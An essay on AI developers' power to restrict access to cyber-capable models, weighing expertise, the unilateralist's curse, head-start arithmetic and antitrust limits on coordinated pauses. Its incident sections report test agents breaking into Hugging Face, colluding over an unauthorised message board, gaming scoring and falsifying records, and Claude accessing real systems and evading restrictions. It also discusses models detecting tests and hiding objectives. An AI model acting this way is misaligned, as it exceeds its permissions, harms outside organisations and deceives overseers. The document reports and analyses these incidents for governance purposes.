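Health care already uses AI to find software flaws. Hook (2026) reports in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* that Epic, a Wisconsin company that makes health records software, used an Anthropic model to find risks that could have let hackers in undetected. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* that the health-care group CHAI set up a work group in August 2026 to help organisations both defend themselves against frontier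 models and use them.

Imagine a network of ten hospitals that runs some of its own software and applies for access to a model that can find flaws in that software. The developer refuses because the network's login system is weak and a criminal might use a stolen password to reach the model.

Suppose first that two rivals sell an equally good model and would accept the hospital network. The network signs up with one of them and starts its checks two weeks late, a small loss that its patients will probably never notice. The developer that refused has made an ordinary business choice, and the hospitals would have little to complain about even if its only reason had been tedious paperwork.

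Now suppose that no other company has a comparable model. The network can use weaker models or hire human testers, but people as skilled as the model are rare and expensive. Epic may repair the records software for all its customers, but nobody outside the network is likely to check the network's own programs. If attackers get a similar model first, they could steal medical records or shut down the computers that schedule operations. Patients would then suffer from a decision that neither they nor their doctors made, and those who arrive unconscious by ambulance can't choose a hospital based on its access to security tools.

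The refusal might still be correct, because a criminal who got in through the network's weak logins could use the model to attack other hospitals. But the developer is weighing the safety of one group of patients against that of another, and its decision binds both. Governments make similar decisions when they allocate scarce vaccines, and people expect them to answer for the result. Here the developer is exercising public power, and the objections to rule by experts apply to it.

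The developer could send the network the same letter, for the same reason, in both cases, but the hospitals and their patients depend on the developer more in one case than in the other. That dependence can change overnight, when a rival releases an equal model or withdraws one, or gradually, as hospitals replace human testers with AI or attackers get better tools.

Nozick suggested that a patent should last roughly as long as other people would have needed to invent the same thing. A developer's power over access may also last only until others catch up. Open-weight models have recently done so in less than a year. The developer can reduce that power sooner by finding a safer way to help the people it refuses, such as the repair-only security products that Anthropic has allowed since August.

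## Do developers know enough to make the decision?

When no other company sells a comparable model, a developer needs a better reason to refuse an applicant than owning the model. The obvious reason is that the developer knows more, which is also Plato's reason for having the navigator steer the ship. The developer has tested the model and the applicant hasn't, so the developer is probably the better judge of what could go wrong.

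### The case from knowledge

A developer normally learns what a new model can do before anyone else. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its staff had spent weeks using it to find software flaws, while most software companies could not try it. Developers also withhold some of what they know from the public. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its report on Mythos Preview's risks, but let its technical staff read the full text and said that some outside reviewers would see it too. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios (2026) that much more capable models were coming soon and asked people to "take our word for it".

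Developers can also act before a legislature could. Altman first testified to the US Congress in 2023 and expected it to pass a basic framework for advanced AI. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that it had not done so three years later. Altman blamed the pace of the technology, which makes it hard to know what to regulate. Officials can act much faster than legislators, as the June directive on Anthropic's models showed, but they can only respond to a danger they have heard about.

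The last part of the case is that a developer can release a model later but can never recall published weights. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model's weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Publishing them would bring benefits worth 1 unit a month, but if they were dangerous, the harm would be 100 units. Testing for two more months would forgo at most 2 units of benefits, while publishing immediately would carry an expected harm of 10 units (10% of 100), so the developer should wait.

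The argument for waiting fails if two more months of testing would reveal nothing, because the developer would then face the same choice after losing 2 units. Delay does more harm if attackers are about to get a similar model from someone else, because defenders lose time to prepare. The argument is also weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can withdraw it.

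### Dahl's nuclear specialists

Dahl tested the case for guardianship on nuclear weapons because he thought hardly any other field supported it better. Decisions about these weapons were technically very difficult, and no other decisions could affect so many people. Dahl asked whether the American officials, officers and scientists who managed the weapons had the moral understanding and technical knowledge that guardians would need.

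Dahl thought specialists' expertise was too narrow, because mastering one subject leaves them ignorant of most others. He proposed that scientists and philosophers who claim to be exceptions should test themselves by setting out policies in a dozen fields and letting specialists in each field examine them. He expected most of us to find the results unconvincing.

The specialists also made some basic errors:

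- The United States fitted its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to smaller missiles with one warhead each.
- As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.
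- An aide had to keep a locked case near the president, containing the coded messages for ordering a nuclear strike. The official who looked after it under several presidents wrote that none of them could open it. New presidents received at most one memo about its contents.

Dahl picked these examples to make a case, so they are weak evidence of how often specialists got things right. But the errors all came from misjudging a rival or overlooking something mundane, not from ignorance of physics. The first leak of Mythos Preview was similar. The chat group got in with a contractor's access and a good guess, which Anthropic could not have foreseen by testing the model's abilities.

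Decisions about access also rest on forecasts, such as who will misuse a model and how soon rivals will catch up. Dahl cites a review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that in many fields experts predict the future little better than lay people. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 may have been a poor forecast, although the staged release makes it hard to tell.

Dahl's simpler objection is that technical knowledge does not settle moral questions. The people who set nuclear policy had to decide how much risk of war to accept for the sake of deterrence, which targets were permissible, and whether to retaliate once deterrence had failed and retaliation could only kill more people. Dahl saw no reason to think the specialists were unusually good at making these decisions, and he suspected that their training might even have dulled their moral sense.

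### An epidemic with no expert answer

Dahl's most precise objection concerns risk, and he illustrated it with an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An unusual flu is about to reach the United States and will kill 600 people unless the government acts. The government can choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

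The programmes have the same expected value, which is the average result if the same situation came up many times. The first saves 200 people every time, and the second saves 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 people on average. A person could reasonably choose either the certain programme or the one that gives all 600 a chance, and an epidemiologist's expertise cannot determine which choice is right.

Most people choose the certain programme when the description counts lives saved. When it counts deaths instead, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The programmes are the same as before, yet most people now prefer the gamble. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

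The same effect could influence decisions about Project Glasswing. A developer could describe the project as giving about 200 organisations a head start over attackers, or as leaving hundreds of thousands of others without the best tools. Writing out the numbers both ways would help the developer notice if its judgment changes with the description, but would not help it decide how cautious to be.

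Real decisions are harder, because nobody knows the probabilities. Dahl imagines two nuclear strategies. One makes war less likely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the United States. The other makes war more likely, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Expected deaths are the same if war is four times as likely under the second strategy. Nobody can measure that ratio, and a person who knew it would still have to decide whether losing a whole country is worse than four times the chance of losing a quarter of it.

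Restricting a model involves a similar trade-off. It keeps the model away from many attackers, but it also leaves more of their targets unprepared if those attackers get an equally good model elsewhere. A developer can estimate some of the quantities involved better than most people can, but beyond those estimates it is choosing how cautious to be on behalf of other people.

### What tests can show

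Dahl was writing about the experts of his own time, and AI developers may know their subject better than those experts did. Developers' tests are good at showing that a model has an ability. For example, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for Firefox in testing.

Showing that a model lacks a property is much harder than showing that it has one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can establish that a capability is present but not that a hidden objective is absent. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one, so more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

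This is a practical problem, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier model, on three extreme scenarios but decided not to publish the full results. The model's responses had often mentioned being in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation, according to company documentation quoted by Willison. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported in November that abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

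Developers have one advantage over almost everyone else because they can look inside the model. Researchers can train a simple program, called a linear probe, to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such probes detected 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Using a probe requires the model's weights and a record of its internal activity, and independent testers rarely get either. But Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough yet to prove that a model has no hidden objectives.

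A developer that has watched a model do something dangerous therefore has good evidence for restricting it, but tests that find nothing are weaker evidence that general release is safe. Inconclusive results, like those of the 2025 tests of whether models could help with biological weapons, give a developer a reason for caution. They don't establish how likely an attack is, or how many biologists the developer should turn away to prevent one.

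### Incidents in the companies' own tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and tried to keep them isolated from one another. Some broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company, spoke with nine of its researchers, and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined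 the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scoring. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, apparently as small experiments.

OpenAI ran the test, owned the models and held most of the records, so if the argument from knowledge is right, it should have understood the danger better than anyone. But several of its researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had therefore either failed to notice this behaviour or failed to stop it before July.

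About 95% of the agents in the attack that harmed Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that no customer could use. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous still has to contain it, and people outside the company have no say in how carefully it does so.

The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered, excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the scope, and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that the model made errors they did not catch for some time, and that they can't rule out that it misled them. Their account is therefore less certain than it would be for a simpler incident that people could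 investigate by hand.

Outside specialists misjudged the incident too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong when she began investigating. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately to steal the answers to their tasks. In fact, the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked. She and her colleagues discovered the falsified records only on the second-to-last day of their investigation.

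Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

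That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left some out. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found the missing transcripts and, among them, a fourth case from January. By then it had been making decisions about access for about seven months without knowing that one of its models had broken into a real system. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). This search was very thorough, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct.

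The four cases all came from cybersecurity tests. In October the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes less serious behaviour of four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction or a fee to reach data;
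- evading the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

These actions happened during ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms, according to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean community of AI developers. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some failures, but acknowledged that people give models vague tasks every day. It turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it had checked its security and monitoring.

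Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further review with more reassuring results. The company found no case of a model escaping Anthropic's own test environment to reach systems it should not have. It did find that models had exploited several misconfigured environments, without compromising anything outside them. It has since added a program that detects and blocks escape attempts and alerts a person.

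These episodes reflect both well and badly on developers. Outsiders would have learned much less without the companies' records and cooperation, and both companies published findings that embarrassed them. But the companies found out late, and partly through outsiders. The incidents also involve what models did in tests, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a company can predict what its customers will do.

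### Choosing whom to admit

Even perfect tests would not settle which organisations a developer should admit first. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it stressed that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Counting the people affected favours large companies and large countries, so it isn't a purely technical standard. An attack that cut off all of Denmark's electricity would affect about six million people, and a Dane might reasonably think that the loss of a whole country's power should be given more weight than a head count would give it.

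Suppose a developer instead gave priority to democracies, so that they could protect their institutions before attackers had a similar model. It would need to decide which states are democratic enough. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy, and measuring it is especially difficult while events are unfolding. An elected government might be locking up its opponents while remaining a close ally of the developer's home country. If rival governments both claimed to have won an election, the developer could help one secure the state's computers, or refuse both and leave the stronger side with its advantage. And if it supplied a small democracy, a powerful authoritarian neighbour might demand the same access and threaten the smaller state until the demand was met.

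A developer could try to avoid these problems by admitting only credible defenders of the common good, but people disagree about who those are. An American company may think they are the firms that run the software its customers use. Someone in a smaller country may trust their national cybersecurity agency more than any American firm, and may see the agency's exclusion as a reason to worry about the model.

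The choice of partners needn't be arbitrary. A developer can recognise clearly unsuitable applicants, such as a criminal group or a company with no security staff, without a theory of democracy. The choice becomes political when the developer must decide which of the many applicants who would use the model responsibly should get it first.

Developers already make moral choices of this kind when they decide how a model should behave. Altman said in 2025 that philosophers and ethicists had informed OpenAI's code of behaviour for its models, but that he and the board made the final decisions. He told Tucker Carlson that he wanted the code to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune (2025), and conceded that nobody could get the balance perfectly right. No survey can settle how much the views of, say, Indonesian Muslims should count against those of Californian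 engineers, so whoever sets the weights has to decide.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to share some of this unease. In a television interview in November 2025, he said that he should not be one of the people deciding AI's future (Rogelberg 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

### How much harm to accept

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about how much harm is tolerable. Altman told Politico in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Altman would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI. But Altman would not accept the gravest dangers, such as people seriously losing control of AI.

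Altman also said that some people consider AI so dangerous that a single laboratory should hold it and share the gains. He understood the view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". His objection fits a worry he has expressed elsewhere that a few companies or people will end up controlling AI while everyone else loses their say (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

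Anthropic has taken a stricter line, though the difference is one of degree. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and in September Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. But Altman backed Amodei's appeal the same day, and Anthropic told Politico that the rules it wants would apply only to frontier models. Anthropic must accept some harm too, since it sells Fable 5.2 to the public and no company's safeguards stop every attacker.

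The two companies run similar tests and hire similar specialists, so more testing seems unlikely to lead them to agree. They might disagree even if they accepted the same probabilities, because Altman gives more weight to what people can do with AI and Anthropic gives more to preventing misuse. Their choice resembles the epidemic problem, except that the numbers are unknown.

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make this choice, and argues that most people would reject it. She cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The polls suggest that the American public is more cautious than the companies. But the pollsters did not ask how many scams people would accept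 in exchange for a better medicine, and they did not survey anyone outside the US. Nobody elected Amodei either, and a person who dies because a hospital could not get a restricted tool has as much reason to complain as the victim of a scam.

### Knowing more than the alternatives

A defender of developers can accept all these failings and reply that a guardian only has to know more than whoever would otherwise decide. Anthropic overlooked a break-in for seven months, but it still knew more about Claude than any legislature did. Dahl's nuclear specialists made serious mistakes, but he doesn't show that anyone else would have done better, except on the decision about warheads, where critics predicted the outcome. Government testers can also be taken by surprise: the UK's AI Security Institute has reported an incident in which agents acted without authorisation while it was testing Mythos 5.

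The reply is strongest in the first days or weeks after a developer discovers a dangerous ability. Nobody else has seen the results, the question is mostly technical, and the developer can reverse a decision to wait. An employee who smells gas can clear a shop without consulting the customers. But having smelled gas wouldn't justify keeping the shop closed for a year, because by then an engineer could have inspected the pipes.

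The reply is weaker when the decision depends on facts about the applicant. A hospital knows its own software, staff and patients better than Anthropic does, and it may be the better judge of how much harm losing access would do. The reply hardly works on moral questions. A developer understands the likely consequences of its choice better than most people, which should make its moral judgement better informed, but it can share that advantage by explaining the consequences to someone else.

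The public could also draw on a developer's knowledge without leaving the decision to the developer. The developer could report its test results to people who then decide how much risk to accept, as generals advise a government that decides whether to go to war. Dahl quotes the French prime minister Georges Clemenceau's remark that war is too important to leave to the generals, and concludes that technical experts should be governed rather than govern.

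A developer's knowledge advantage over everyone else depends partly on what it chooses to share. OpenAI first gave the METR investigators about 285 selected transcripts, which left them with an incomplete picture of the attack, and they pointed out the gaps. OpenAI then invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, and they substantially revised their findings. The investigators had the skill to understand the incident from the start, and lacked only the files.

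## What can one developer's restraint achieve if others release?

A developer can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation only while nobody else offers it. If it has the only capable model, it can claim that its restraint prevents harm. If rivals will soon release something similar, restraint can at most delay the harm, and the developer has to show that the benefit of the delay outweighs the loss to the people denied access.

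### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and releasing any one of them would do more harm than good. All five developers care only about the common good. Each tests its model carefully, but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one releases its model.

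When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most optimistic view of the action decides for everyone, and that view is usually too optimistic. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. If N actors each independently have a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, that chance is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

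One of their examples is the wild rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced it, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The hydrogen bomb is harder to judge. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

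If one of the five developers never releases, whatever its tests show, the other four can still make the mistake, so the chance of a release is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The difference of about seven percentage points is the chance that the abstaining developer would have been the only one to make the mistake. In all other cases, its restraint doesn't change whether the ability gets out, though it may change when.

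The curse is worst for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights, and milder for access that a developer can withdraw.

The same arithmetic works in reverse when any one developer can block a release. If all five developers had to approve a safe model before anyone released it, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would block it. Giving every developer a veto would therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many.

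*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse is overstated because acting alone usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues take a similar objection seriously, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included people outside the government.

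### What shared evidence changes

The 41% figure depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same evidence and reasoned about it the same way, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%.

The five developers can do much better by comparing independent judgements. If each released only when most of the five thought it safe, a mistaken release would require at least three to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is under 1%. They don't need a formal vote, since a developer that knows the others' conclusions can decide by itself to follow the majority.

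A developer can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders know that the winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize, so they bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, a developer that is alone in wanting to release should ask why nobody else has done so. In one of the paper's models, a single actor should go ahead if its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also argues that the curse is not a flaw of collective action as such, and that actors who know they are fallible behave more cautiously.

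Comparing results helps less when the developers' mistakes have a common cause. If models can tell when someone is testing them, five companies that run similar tests may all get falsely reassuring results. Developers may also be unable to share the most useful evidence safely, since an account of how a model breaks into a system could help an attacker. Even developers that agree on the facts may disagree about how much harm to accept, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to.

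### Buying time

Even when a developer cannot stop an ability from spreading, its restraint may give defenders a head start, because rivals rarely release on the same day. The value of that head start depends on how quickly defenders use it.

Suppose defenders who have a restricted model fix 15% of the remaining dangerous flaws in their software each month. They would have fixed 39% of the original flaws after three months (1 − 0.85³) and 68% after seven. Both this rate and the slower one in the table are assumed, not measured.

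| Head start | Flaws fixed at 15% a month | Flaws fixed at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 14% |
| 7 months | 68% | 30% |
| 12 months | 86% | 46% |

Each extra month helps less than the one before, because fewer flaws remain. At the faster rate, the first three months remove 39 of every 100 flaws, and the next four months remove only 29 more. What other people lose by waiting doesn't shrink in the same way.

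The faster rate may be optimistic. By November, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported from its own scans of open-source software, although many of the reports were recent. Anthropic wrote in June that the model could find flaws quickly, and that the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. A developer that wants its restraint to achieve more might therefore do better to pay for repairs than to extend the delay.

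The model also shows why restricted release can be better than no release. If the developer withholds its AI entirely, defenders get the same number of months but have to work with weaker tools.

Extra time can be useful for research as well as repairs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

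### How long is the head start?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits for software flaws. One gives the model descriptions of 898 real flaws and counts how many the model can use to run its own commands on the target. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

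Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, so a rival exactly on the trend would have matched it in about November 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was itself about three months ahead of the trend, so the strongest competitor was probably less than seven months behind. At the assumed repair rate of 15% a month, defenders could fix 39% of their flaws in 3 months, the low end of the interval, and 88% in 13 months, the high end. That range is too wide to settle whether the restriction was worthwhile.

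In some early comparisons, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch explains that several of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. The version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly stronger. It completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

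The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch had no good benchmark for this ability, so it counted publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 21 organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners credits for using the model, and they may have found more flaws simply because they searched harder.

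Other models could already do some of the same work. The security start-up AISLE reported that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This only partly replicates Mythos Preview's work, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching a large program for an unknown one. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

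Anthropic's restraint therefore probably kept the model best at writing exploits away from most attackers for some months, but it may have done little to stop them finding flaws, because they could use other models for that.

How long the head start lasts depends mostly on open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw them or enforce safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025. That estimate is a year old and covers general ability, so it is at best a rough guide to how far behind they are at writing exploits. In June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. The earliest date in that forecast was the beginning of December.

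Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, a developer that still refuses a hospital access denies it the tool without stopping attackers from getting an equivalent. A developer that justifies a restriction as buying time should therefore set an expected end date, and bring that date forward if rivals catch up sooner.

### The costs of delay

Giving partners a head start harms the organisations that have to wait. Suppose that partners with access fix 15% of their remaining flaws each month, while everyone else, using weaker tools, fixes 5%. When attackers get a similar model after seven months, the partners still have about 32 of every 100 original flaws, and the others have about 70. Attackers can then concentrate on the organisations that the developer excluded.

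Those organisations can still use older models, which are already good at finding flaws. Before it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Security, a product that uses its publicly available models to scan software and suggest repairs. The main thing outsiders lack is the ability to write a working exploit, which is the surest way to check that a suspected flaw is real. Without that ability, a small security team can spend much of its time on false alarms.

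Large companies also tend to get access first, since they run the software that most people use. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes Project Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". That description leaves out the smaller organisations in the programme, but the programme still had only about 200 participants. A big firm's repairs protect its customers but not a town council that runs its own software. Early access can also become a source of power if the lead it gives lasts.

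Withholding a model also delays researchers. Those outside Project Glasswing had to wait nine weeks for Fable 5, whose safeguards limit its use in biology. If a delay holds up a medicine, some people will die waiting for it. Amodei, who wants the industry to go more slowly, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Deaths caused by delay are hard to count because nobody knows which discoveries a withheld model would have led to, but the number should not be assumed to be zero.

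A developer that slows down may lose its lead to a less careful one. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. This risk applies mainly to companies that slow their development of new models. A company that limits a finished model to vetted users can still improve it and sell other models.

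Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that one company can still influence the rest through a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. There is some evidence that rivals do copy each other. When Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a product. Anthropic has since made a sacrifice of the larger kind by delaying training, as Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It is too early to tell whether anyone will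 copy the delay.

### Why agreeing to wait is legally risky

If the leading developers agreed to wait, none would fall behind the others by being careful, and the most optimistic developer could no longer decide for the rest. A large group of American microbiologists made a similar agreement in 1974, when they stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

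In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The companies' difficulty, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), was that no laboratory could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

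But AI companies compete for customers, and an agreement between competitors to supply less may be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the problem under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

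Safety might not be an adequate defence even if a court considered it. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. A company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

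The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has agreed to nothing. A formal agreement is much riskier. To make one work, companies would need to state what triggers the pause, notify one another, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who cheats, all of which would help prosecutors prove that an agreement existed. Separate contracts between each company and the same outside auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test could still stop another's product.

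On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the leaders had agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also cite the July statement as an earlier sign of coordination. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accept that each company may slow down individually and object only to the companies doing so collectively. The plaintiffs will have to show that public statements of support amounted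 to an agreement.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

The request drew considerable suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration later described the companies' request as digging a moat, or barrier against competitors. The article also says the companies sought a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei's essay asked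 for. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the campaign "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Others see antitrust law as a real problem with a limited solution. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks, and Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports a Senate attempt to pass an exemption. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies are already freer to work together on safety than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debated in November whether existing law already allows enough cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance.

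Developers may be able to get part of the benefit without a joint promise to hold back, which is the riskiest kind of agreement. In the example of the five developers, most of the improvement came from knowing what the others had concluded. Companies could share safety test results and then decide separately whether to release, which is probably easier to defend. But sharing results would only reduce honest mistakes. A company that knows its model is dangerous may still release it because it fears that a rival will release one first.

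An agreement among developers would also leave out most of the people it affects. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act could exclude the public and anyone who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it too dangerous. If five AI companies voted on a release, for example, a researcher who had refused to build such a model would have no vote.

Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model's dangerous abilities pass a set threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also let elected representatives decide when to stop. But American law would not bind every developer, and if each country made its own rules, the most optimistic government could decide for all the others.

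## Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

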